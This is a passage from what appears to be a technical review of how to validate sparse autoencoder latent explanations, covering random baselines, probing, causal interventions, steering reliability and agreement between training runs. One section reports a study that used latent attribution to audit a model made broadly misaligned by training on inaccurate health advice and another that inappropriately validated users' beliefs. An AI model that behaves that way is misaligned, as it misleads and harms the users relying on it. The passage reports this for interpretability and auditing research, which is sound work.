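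A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the random start, but it leaves considerable room for learning. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u a direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. A learned direction at the limit is

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u.$$

Training can choose u freely, so the latent's direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that its start did not resemble at all. For comparison, the layer has 2,304 dimensions, and the best match to a given feature among 73,728 purely random directions would typically have a cosine of only

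$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 73{,}728}{2{,}304}}\approx 0.1.$$

Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10<sup>−315</sup> that any soft-frozen latent can match an arbitrary feature exactly. This rules out perfect alignment, but a latent can respond mostly to the right texts without it. The soft-frozen dictionary is better described as an SAE with restricted learning than as a random baseline.

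They chose the limit based on ordinary training. After 10 percent of the training steps, an SAE already explained 82 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 86 percent at the end, while cosines with the starting directions were still around 0.8. This supports their suggestion that much of the improvement in reconstruction needs only small changes in direction, but it doesn't show that the remaining changes are unimportant for the meaning of latents.

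They also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, which leave learned components of length 0.44 and 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.73 at the first limit and 0.69 at the second, while results on the probing and editing tests below changed less. They did not score explanations at these limits, so it is unknown whether the 0.88 would hold.

### The baseline that matters for explanations

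An explanation is based on the texts on which a latent is active, and the encoder determines which texts those are. In both decoder baselines, training can adjust the encoder freely because, as Shi and colleagues point out in their survey, the unfrozen parts still learn. A latent with a random decoder direction could therefore have an encoder that responds to a clear concept, and the latent's explanation would deserve a high score. The randomness would cast doubt on what the direction does in the model, but not on the description of when the latent is active.

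The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for explanations, because it fixes what each latent measures before any training. Its results differ from those of ordinary SAEs by much more than 0.02. If about 30 percent of its latents score above 0.7 and none can score above 1, its average can't exceed

$$0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.7=0.79.$$

The ordinary SAE averages 0.90, so at least two thirds of its latents must score above 0.7. A score above 0.7 is therefore between 2.2 and 3.3 times as common with the trained encoder as with the random one. By Bayes' rule, such a score would raise the probability that a latent has a trained encoder from 50 percent to between 69 and 77 percent. This is modest evidence, though a higher threshold might give a larger ratio.

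The 30 percent still matters because these latents respond to random directions in a trained model's activations, yet some have explanations that predict unseen texts fairly well. Local clustering could explain this, because a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a group of related texts. Such a latent can have a useful description even though the SAE never learned to detect the concept. But most explanations of these latents did not predict new texts well, whereas most of BERT's random directions had seemed to have a pattern. Testing descriptions on new texts, including texts that don't activate the latent, evidently rules out many of the patterns suggested by the top examples.

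### Probing and editing with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also ran two tests that don't use explanations. In one, sparse probing, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, then measured how well a classifier could detect the concept from this latent alone.

The editing test, called RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact without disturbing others. It replaces the values of some latents in the activations for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", using a learned mask to select the latents. After a successful edit, the model outputs "Japan" as the country Paris is in but still outputs "French" as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

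The table gives the results for BatchTopK, a type of SAE that keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in the paper's table matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. The abstract's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs rests on two different baselines: the frozen decoder, which scores 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.73 on editing. The trained SAE scores 0.72 on each. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs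 per SAE, the remaining comparisons do not show that the methods are equal.

Probing is nevertheless a weak test of what a latent means. With a frozen encoder, the best of 73,728 latents still had an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers attribute such results to the size of the dictionary. The search for a deception latent had the same selection problem.

The editing results are harder to interpret. At the other layer of Gemma and in Llama, trained SAEs and baselines all scored near 0.5, so Shi and colleagues consider only the layer in the table informative. At that layer, the soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained one, but the two baselines with a fully random part did clearly worse. The learned mask can also combine many latents, so a successful edit may show that the dictionary can express the difference between Paris and Tokyo without showing that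 any single latent stands for a country.

A stricter test limits how many latents the researcher may change. Shi and colleagues report such a test on GPT-2, using sentences in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. They checked whether changing a few latents had the same effect as inserting activations from a different sentence. A frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. Random directions seem to be a better substitute for trained ones when many of them can be combined.

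### Artificial data with known features

Random baselines measure how much of a score could arise without learning, but they can't show whether a trained SAE found the right features. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active per sample at random strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the same average number active per sample. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

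| How often features occur | Type of SAE | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | TopK | Not stated | 99.9% |
| All equally often | BatchTopK | About 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
| Some far more often than others | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| Some far more often than others | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

The second setting is closer to real text, where some features are much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance there, but three found fewer than a tenth of the features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data well while missing most of the features that produced it.

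These percentages are still far above the random baseline, since a random dictionary of this size would almost certainly recover no features by the same standard. The recovered features were also almost exclusively the most frequent ones. In the artificial data, feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. If an SAE recovered only the most frequent 8 percent of features, those would account for about 55 percent of all feature activations. The most frequent 43 percent would account for about 99 percent. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still cover most of the activity on a typical sample, but it would mislead someone who relied on it to detect something rare.

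It's uncertain how far the result carries over to language models. The researchers argue that realistic correlations between features would only make recovery harder, but their artificial data may be harder than real activations in another respect. When 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, overlaps disturb a reading along any other direction by about √(20/100), or 0.45, times the strength of a typical feature. With 160 active directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.26. TopK's clear advantage on artificial data also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

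A second artificial benchmark, with correlated features, gave a similar ranking. TopK's average best cosine with the true features was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active latents, while the other types ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. These tests compare only directions, because artificial features have no texts from which to write an explanation or check whether it is true.

Even a correct direction would not guarantee a correct explanation. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that an SAE can reconstruct the data perfectly and have the right dictionary while its latents take the wrong values. Feature absorption is a related case. In the earlier two-latent example, comparing directions would count "starts with S" as recovered, even though the general latent was inactive on "short".

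## Whether interventions confirm an explanation

A random baseline shows how high a score can be without learning, but it can't establish claim 4 in the earlier list, that the model's later computation uses the latent. A latent can contain information that no later layer uses. To test for use, a researcher has to change the latent's value while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

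### Three ways to change a latent

If a latent has the direction d, changing its activation from a to a′ changes the model's activations from x to

$$x' = x + (a'-a)\,d,$$

and the later layers continue from x′. The three common interventions differ in how the researcher chooses a′.

In ablation, the researcher sets a′ to zero or to the latent's average value and checks whether the output gets worse. In steering, the researcher sets a′ to a high value and checks whether the output moves towards the concept. In an interchange intervention, the researcher copies a′ from the model's run on another input. If the latent carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs, the output should change to the one that fits the other input.

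### What rival hypotheses predict

Huang and colleagues illustrate the interchange intervention with the prompt "The year after Y is". The model processes "The year after 2023 is", but one neuron gets the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model takes the year from this neuron, it should answer 2001, and if it still answers 2024, it doesn't use the neuron in this way. In general, they require for every base input b and source input s that

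$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

where M is the model and τ picks out the relevant part of its output.

Suppose latent L has the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" and activations of 2 on "2000", 4 on "2001", 6 on "2002" and 8 on "2003". The table shows the answers that four hypotheses predict.

| How the model uses L | "The year after 2002 is", L switched off | The same prompt, L copied from "2000" | "The number after 2002 is", L copied from "2000" |
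|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the year from L's strength | Often wrong | 2001 | 2003 |
| It reads any number in this range from L's strength | Often wrong | 2001 | 2001 |
| It uses L only as a sign of the period, for instance to recall who was president | 2003 | 2003 | 2003 |
| It does not use L | 2003 | 2003 | 2003 |

An intervention is only informative about an explanation if the task depends on what the explanation claims. Ablation can show that L matters for the year task, but not whether L represents years or numbers, which the prompt about numbers can show. None of the three tests separates the last two hypotheses, because the task can be done without knowing the period. To separate them, a researcher could switch L off in questions about who held office in 2002.

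### The experiment on GPT-2 neurons

The year prompt was an illustration. For the experiment, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that appear in 27 percent of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. They wrote two tasks for each concept. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense and choosing the right pronoun for "Alice". For each task, they took at least 30 inputs that the model answered correctly and paired them at random into 256 combinations of base and source.

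Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped the values of whole groups of neurons. They ranked neurons in three ways and intervened on the top 1 to 100 percent of each ranking. One ranking used GPT-4's explanations, another was random, and the third favoured neurons that were active on the concept's tokens in the test inputs and inactive on the other tokens. They measured success by the share of pairs on which the output changed to the one expected from the source input.

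On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones. On numbers, they did better than random neurons but far worse than those in the third ranking. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

The third ranking also uses only activations, so activation patterns did help find neurons that the model uses, but the explanations lost much of this information. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanations, though, because the third ranking came from the test inputs themselves. Rare concepts also weaken the test. Only 0.1 percent of explanations mention plurals, so even the top 1 percent of a ranking will mostly contain neurons with explanations about something else.

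### Interpretability scores and steering success

To ask a similar question about SAEs, Wang and colleagues trained 90 of them, 30 for each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score from SAEBench and a steering score. To get the steering score, they steered the model with 100 latents per SAE while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept in the latent's description, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

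Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is 1 if both scores rank all SAEs in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.298 means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The association was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, where tau was 0.54, and slightly but not significantly negative for those with 520 or more.

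These scores are averages over many latents, so they don't show whether an SAE's better-explained latents are also better for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between single latents' explanation scores and their causal effects.

Arad and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing latents that detect something in the input from latents that promote something in the output. They first find the tokens that a latent's direction would favour if the model converted it directly into a prediction. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on these tokens. The output score measures how much more likely the highest-ranked of these tokens becomes when the researchers amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". In Gemma 2, latents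 in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third tended to show the opposite pattern, and few latents scored high on both.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering. The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement, but the baseline for that figure is another team's published scores. Compared with the paper's own run without selection, the improvement was 1.9-fold at one layer and 1.2-fold at the other.

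Wang and colleagues also selected latents by their effect on the model's next-token predictions. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale up to 2. Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering scores fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. They conclude that interpretability does not predict steering among the most useful latents. But they recalculated only the steering score for the selected latents and kept the interpretability score of the whole SAE. The association may have weakened partly because the two scores no longer described the same latents.

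### Descriptions based on a latent's effects

If a latent's effects can differ from its triggers, an explainer should look at both. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to describe the effects. The first, VocabProj, converts the latent's direction d into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

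$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions. An explainer then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This method doesn't intervene on the model, so it shows what the direction would do if it reached the output unchanged. The second method, TokenChange, intervenes by amplifying the latent on 32 random prompts, then gives the explainer the tokens with the largest average change in score.

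To test whether a description captured a latent's effects, researchers steered the model with that latent and, separately, with two random ones. A language model then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description. For one group of Gemma 2 dictionaries, it succeeded with 49 percent of the usual descriptions, 57 percent of those from VocabProj and 55 percent of those from TokenChange, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. The usual descriptions were better at predicting which inputs activate a latent. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests.

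Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

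One latent is active on sentences about competition in business and promotes words to do with war, so it seems to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Both descriptions are true, but "business competition" would mislead someone steering with the latent, and "war" would mislead someone using it to find texts about war. When two descriptions aren't clearly related, one of them may be wrong, or the latent may have several roles. Such cases might be more common among latents in general, because the sample contains only descriptions that passed both tests.

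An output description is also limited because it has to express a latent's effect in tokens, which is difficult when the latent tracks, for example, a word's position in a sentence.

### When steering produces the wrong word

One of Arad and colleagues' examples is a latent in an early layer that is active on the word "primary". They steered with it after "She saw a". At low strength nothing changed, at medium strength the text mentioned a teacher, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school". They count this as a failure because the steered text is neither fluent nor about the word "primary".

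Steering failed to produce the word "primary", but the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", after which "school" is a likely next word. This would be expected if later layers use the latent to identify the word the model has just read, so the result fits the description "the word 'primary'" quite well. Similarly, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses". Before steering, a researcher should therefore decide whether the explanation predicts that the model will produce the concept or respond as though it had just read it.

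The repetition is a problem in either case. At high strength, x′ can lie far outside the range of activations that the model normally computes, and the later layers may behave differently there than they do on ordinary text. The earlier experiment on reasoning latents, which steered at twice the maximum activation, had this weakness, as does the output score, which adds ten times the strongest activation on the prompt. A researcher can reduce the problem by keeping a′ within the latent's observed range and by making changes of similar size with random latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched such changes by how far each one moved the model's predictions.

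### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even within the normal range, an intervention can work on average but fail on many inputs. Suppose steering raises the model's preference for the intended answer by 3 points on 60 percent of questions and lowers it by 2 points on the other 40 percent. The average gain is 1 point, which looks like a modest success.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found results like this on real data. Their directions were average differences between a model's activations on answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, rather than SAE latents. They added these directions to the activations of two chat models at several strengths and measured whether the preference for the intended answer rose or fell on each question in 40 datasets. In several datasets, it moved the wrong way on almost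 half of the questions. A later study, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), computed the directions from several types of prompt. All of them had a positive average effect, but 29 to 43 percent of examples moved in the wrong direction.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Some directions worked better when the intended answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options in the examples used to compute the directions. Part of the effect of a direction named after a trait such as corrigibility may therefore come from the letter of the answer.

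*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a short research note, describes an SAE latent involved in completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The latent seemed important for the task when the effect of intervening on it was averaged over the whole dataset. Its activations then showed that it was involved only when the giver's name came first, as here, and not in sentences that began "Mary and John". Looking at activations therefore corrected a conclusion drawn from an intervention. The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average. Reporting results separately for each kind of input would be more informative still, if the researcher chooses the kinds in advance.

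### Directions that the model does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that copying values along a direction can change the output as intended without revealing how the model normally does the task. The mechanism is easiest to see with two directions u and w, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations along u differ between "2000" and "2002", but later layers ignore them. Later layers would respond to changes along w, but the activations along w are always the same. Now take the mixed direction

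$$v = \frac{u+w}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If the source and base differ by δ along u and by nothing along w, they differ by δ/√2 along v. Copying the source's value along v therefore adds

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\,v=\frac{\delta}{2}\,u+\frac{\delta}{2}\,w$$

to the base's activations. The first part has no effect. The second changes the activations along w, which never happens in ordinary text, and this can change the answer. The researcher would conclude that the model reads the year from v, although it normally uses neither u nor w for this purpose.

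This is a particular danger when researchers search for a direction that makes the intervention succeed, because the search can find mixtures like v. SAE training should give some protection, since a latent's direction has to help reconstruct activations and a component along w would only add error. The protection is incomplete because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. A researcher can check by splitting a latent's direction into the part along which activations normally vary and the rest, then testing each part separately.

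### Latents chosen by attribution

OpenAI's interpretability team has compared two ways of finding latents that cause a behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice. An earlier method selected the latents whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. The new method, attribution, estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

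$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((x-\bar x)\cdot d\big).$$

In this formula, g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The first factor, with its minus sign, therefore measures how much a small step along d would raise the answer's probability. The second measures how far the activations x lie above their average $\bar x$ in that direction. A latent that could cause the answer but was at its average level gets an attribution of zero. The formula approximates the effect of ablating a latent to its average value, without a separate run for each of about two million latents.

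Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated the difference in attribution between 35 misaligned answers and 35 aligned answers to the same prompts. They then steered with the top 100 latents from each method. More of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce misaligned behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a user's beliefs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

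The top latent was the same in both cases. GPT-5 described it as long-form political argument with emotionally charged commentary when given its top-activating examples, but as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary" when given texts produced by steering with it. Steering with this latent increased misaligned behaviour by 53 percent and inappropriate validation by 40 percent, more than any other latent tested. An auditor who relied on the first description would probably have dismissed it as a latent about politics.

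Attribution does not solve the problem of the mixed direction v, which would still receive a high attribution because its value varies through u and the output responds to it through w. A large effect also does not show that a latent's name is correct. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the latent "provocative", which fits the steered texts, but "hostile" or "extreme" might fit them just as well.

### What a success or a failure establishes

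Huang and colleagues regard the success of an interchange intervention on even one task as strong evidence for an explanation. This is reasonable for the claim that the model uses the latent L. Suppose a test succeeds 60 percent of the time if the model uses L and 5 percent of the time if it does not. A success then multiplies the odds that the model uses L by 12, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 92 percent. The 5 percent has to include successes caused by damage from strong steering or by pathways that are normally inactive, so the test needs controls for both.

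The same success may provide no evidence for the name. "Years" and "numbers" both predict that copying L from "2000" changes the answer to 2001, so this result doesn't favor either one. As with activation tests, confidence in "years" should rise only after a contrast case where the two predict different answers, such as the prompt "The number after 2002 is".

A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. With the same numbers, a test fails 40 percent of the time if the model uses L and 95 percent of the time if it does not, so a failure lowers the probability that the model uses L from 50 percent to only 30 percent. A test can fail even if the model uses L, because other latents may carry the same information. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* finds that several latents with directions similar to that of a classifier for the behaviour can be about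 equally effective for steering, which suggests that changing one of them may leave much of the information in place. The task may also not need the concept, or the researcher may have predicted the wrong effect, as with "primary". Failures on many well-chosen tasks, with groups of related latents as well as single ones, would be much stronger evidence that the model does not use L.

None of these failures would refute the description of when L is active. L could respond to every mention of the four years and to nothing else, yet have no effect on the model's later computation. Under Harding's criteria, L would then not represent those years, but the label would still help someone find texts about them.

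## Whether agreement between runs, explainers and tests adds confidence

No test described so far excludes every error, but combining several can add confidence in an explanation. For example, a second SAE might contain the same latent, three language models might describe that latent in similar words, and several scores might be high. How much confidence this agreement adds depends on whether all the checks could have gone wrong for the same reason.

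### When three checks are worth more than one

Suppose a correct explanation always passes a test, and a wrong one passes it a third of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which turns even odds into a probability of 75 percent. If wrong explanations pass or fail three such tests independently, three passes multiply the odds by

$$3\times 3\times 3=27,$$

and the probability becomes 96 percent. But if all three tests use the same misleading texts, a wrong explanation that passes one will pass the others too. The second and third passes then add nothing, and the ratio stays at 3.

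Most sets of tests lie somewhere in between. Let s be the share of wrong explanations with a flaw that none of the tests can detect, and let q be the chance that any other wrong explanation passes a given test. After n passes, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)\,q^{\,n}}.$$

The table varies s but keeps the ratio for a single test at 3.

| Wrong explanations with a flaw that all tests miss | Ratio after three passes | Probability, from even odds | Highest ratio that any number of passes can reach |
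|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 96% | No limit |
| 2% | 19 | 95% | 50 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 90% | 10 |
| 33% | 3 | 75% | 3 |

If one wrong explanation in ten has a flaw that all the tests used so far miss, passing a hundred of them can raise the odds that an explanation is correct by at most a factor of 10. A researcher would then learn more from one test of a different kind than from any number of repeats.

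Good tests usually agree because they respond to the same facts. Their agreement adds less confidence if a wrong explanation that passes one tends to pass the others. An explanation's detection, fuzzing and simulation scores often depend on the same activating texts, random inactive texts and scorer, so three high scores are much weaker evidence than passing three independent tests.

### How many latents recur when training starts again

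SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If a latent is an accident of one seed, training with another seed probably won't produce it.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Latents have no natural order, so they first had to match the latents of one SAE to those of another. They used an algorithm that pairs latents one to one and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs, running it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

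By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their latents, and two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. When nine Pythia dictionaries were trained from different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58 percent chance of lacking a counterpart in each new run, only about 1 percent would lack one in all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how easily they recur, with some turning up in nearly every run and others in almost none.

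The share also depends on the SAE. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more of them to be active per token, and it rose with longer training. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe a much higher figure from an earlier study by Leask and colleagues, in which 94 percent of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a counterpart in a second run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That study compared only decoder directions, and its dictionaries were far smaller. Because there is no general recurrence rate, anyone who wants to use recurrence as evidence about a particular latent has to check that latent in dictionaries of the same kind.

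The runs also have to start independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 started from the same seed, and they think another study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on this choice. Shi and colleagues report a similar case from Brzozowski and Chung. Archetypal dictionaries had seemed unusually stable, but they all started from the same point, so they agreed perfectly before training. Their advantage in stability disappeared when the runs started independently.

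### The case for reporting consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs. If they don't, other groups can't reproduce findings about particular latents, and people have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. They also mention SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can't inspect the examples behind an explanation. In that case, a latent that appears in every run is more likely to reflect a stable pattern in the data than an accident of one run.

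Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) published a revised version at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. The two papers share their main experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence. Their measure of agreement between two dictionaries, A and B, with n latents each is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|\cos(a_i,b_j)|,$$

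where M is a way of pairing every latent in A with one in B, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their decoder directions. The measure is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, sign and scale of their latents. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

This figure can't be compared directly with the 42 percent, because an average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80 percent of latents recur. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, used smaller dictionaries, and did not require the encoder directions to match. They got the best results with TopK SAEs and a close variant, whereas Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on activations. The comparisons used different models and settings, so which type is more stable remains an open question.

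Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose no two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same activations, and two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with k latents per token. A theorem by Hillar and Sommer then guarantees that the dictionaries are the same apart from order and scale, provided that the data include a particular set of

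$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 latents, of which 3 are active at a time, that is 940,800 examples. The artificial dataset of this size in the paper had 50,000, yet TopK still recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. The guarantee is therefore stricter than it needs to be in this small case. For a language model, however, reconstruction is imperfect and nobody can check whether the data contain the required examples. Song and colleagues accordingly treat high agreement on real activations as an observation that the theorem does not guarantee.

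### Why a recurring latent can have the wrong label

Agreement between seeds makes it unlikely that a latent is an accident of one random start. It does not rule out errors caused by something all the runs share, such as the language model, the text or the training loss. Feature absorption is an example, because it lowers the loss in every run.

Recurrence is even weaker evidence for the label. Song and colleagues paired the latents of two TopK SAEs and used language models to explain each latent and to rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for the pairs with the least similar directions and 8.3 for those with cosine similarities above 0.58. Each of the five groups had only 20 rated pairs, but the difference is large.

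This result helps people who want to reuse labels from one dictionary in another, but it adds little evidence that the labels are right. Two latents with nearly the same direction tend to be active on the same texts, so the explainer reads similar examples for both and is likely to write similar descriptions. If the latent that responded to "First, I need to" recurred in ten dictionaries, the explainer could call it "reasoning through a problem" ten times. Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still yield plausible explanations that are unfaithful to the model.

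Recurrence also depends on how common a latent's trigger is. In the same pair of SAEs, latents active no more than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while those active at least 26,700 times per million averaged 0.96. A latent for a common punctuation mark may therefore recur more reliably than one for a rare but dangerous behaviour. Song and colleagues worry that selecting latents for consistency will lead people to overlook rare behaviours, minority groups and languages with little training text.

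### Why a latent found once can still be meaningful

Paulo and Belrose generated and scored explanations for all the latents in two of their Pythia dictionaries. Latents found in more runs had higher scores on average, which is some reason to trust recurring latents more. But many latents found in only one run also had high scores. The explanation for one of these, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded within longer words. The researchers picked examples where the first latent scored well and the second badly, so these cases don't show how common such latents are.

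A meaningful latent may fail to recur in another run because the dictionary is too small to represent every feature. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on artificial data made from 800 features. Each SAE had to leave out or merge most of the features, and which ones it left out or merged could differ between runs. Agreement between runs was 0.60, while the average cosine similarity between latents and their best-matching true features was 0.75.

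They also tested the opposite case, with 160 latents for 80 features. The match with the true features rose to 0.95, but agreement between runs was still only 0.77. They conclude that different runs can choose different but equally valid latents. The figures don't quite establish this, because the 0.95 covers only the 80 latents that best match the features, while the 0.77 covers all 160. The other 80 latents could account for most of the disagreement without being valid.

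Another possibility is that two runs find the same information but divide it differently. Suppose one dictionary has latents in the perpendicular directions u and w, and another has

$$\frac{u+w}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{u-w}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both pairs span the same plane, yet no latent in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.71 with any latent in the other. Similar mixing of four directions can lower this maximum to 0.5, and all four latents would then count as missing. Shi and colleagues describe evidence for this from a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which latents that failed to recur lay mostly in a smaller set of dimensions that did recur. These latents also had weak individual effects and responded mainly to rare surface patterns in the text, while the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

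An explanation can still accurately describe when such a latent is active. But the latent's boundaries change from run to run, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the model's own categories. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Several latents that point to the same concept

Latents with related labels that are active on the same text do not provide independent evidence, because the same SAE computes them from the same activations. This limits how much confidence an auditor might gain that the model has recognised a spade when latents for "tools", "gardening" and "digging" are all active on a sentence.

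The set of active latents can also change a great deal when the text hardly changes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put nouns into the sentence "This is a ...", added up to five adjectives (for example, "yellow" before "shovel"), and recorded which latents were active on the noun each time. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on the plain noun became inactive when adjectives were added, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. If the latents stood for separate properties of the object, those for "shovel" should have remained active, with a few for "yellow" joining them.

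Some of these changes may be correct, since a latent for nouns directly after "a" should become inactive when an adjective comes between them. Some of the information was also present elsewhere. When Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE at an earlier layer, about 60 percent of the latents lost in the middle layers were active there. Absorption does not seem to explain all the losses, because SAEs designed to reduce it gave similar results.

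This instability occurs within one SAE, so it isn't evidence about agreement between seeds. It does affect how strongly a match between a label and a text supports the label. If the "tools" latent is active on "shovel" but not on "yellow shovel", its activity on "shovel" was weaker support for the label than it seemed. A tester who wants to count several latents as converging evidence should check that they stay active when the wording changes but the concept is still present, and that they don't all fail together.

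### Three explainers and three scores

DECODE, a system by Kim and colleagues, uses agreement between explainers to find bad explanations. They applied it to all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each latent had explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation had three scores: fuzzing, detection, and a measure of whether its embedding is closer to those of activating texts than to those of random inactive ones.

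The software measures agreement by splitting the explanations into phrases and grouping those with similar meanings. If each explainer writes a single phrase, the consensus score is 1 when all three match, one third when two match, and 0 when none do. Three people with research experience in interpretability then inspected selected latents and sorted them into five categories. A classifier trained on each expert's choices labelled the remaining latents.

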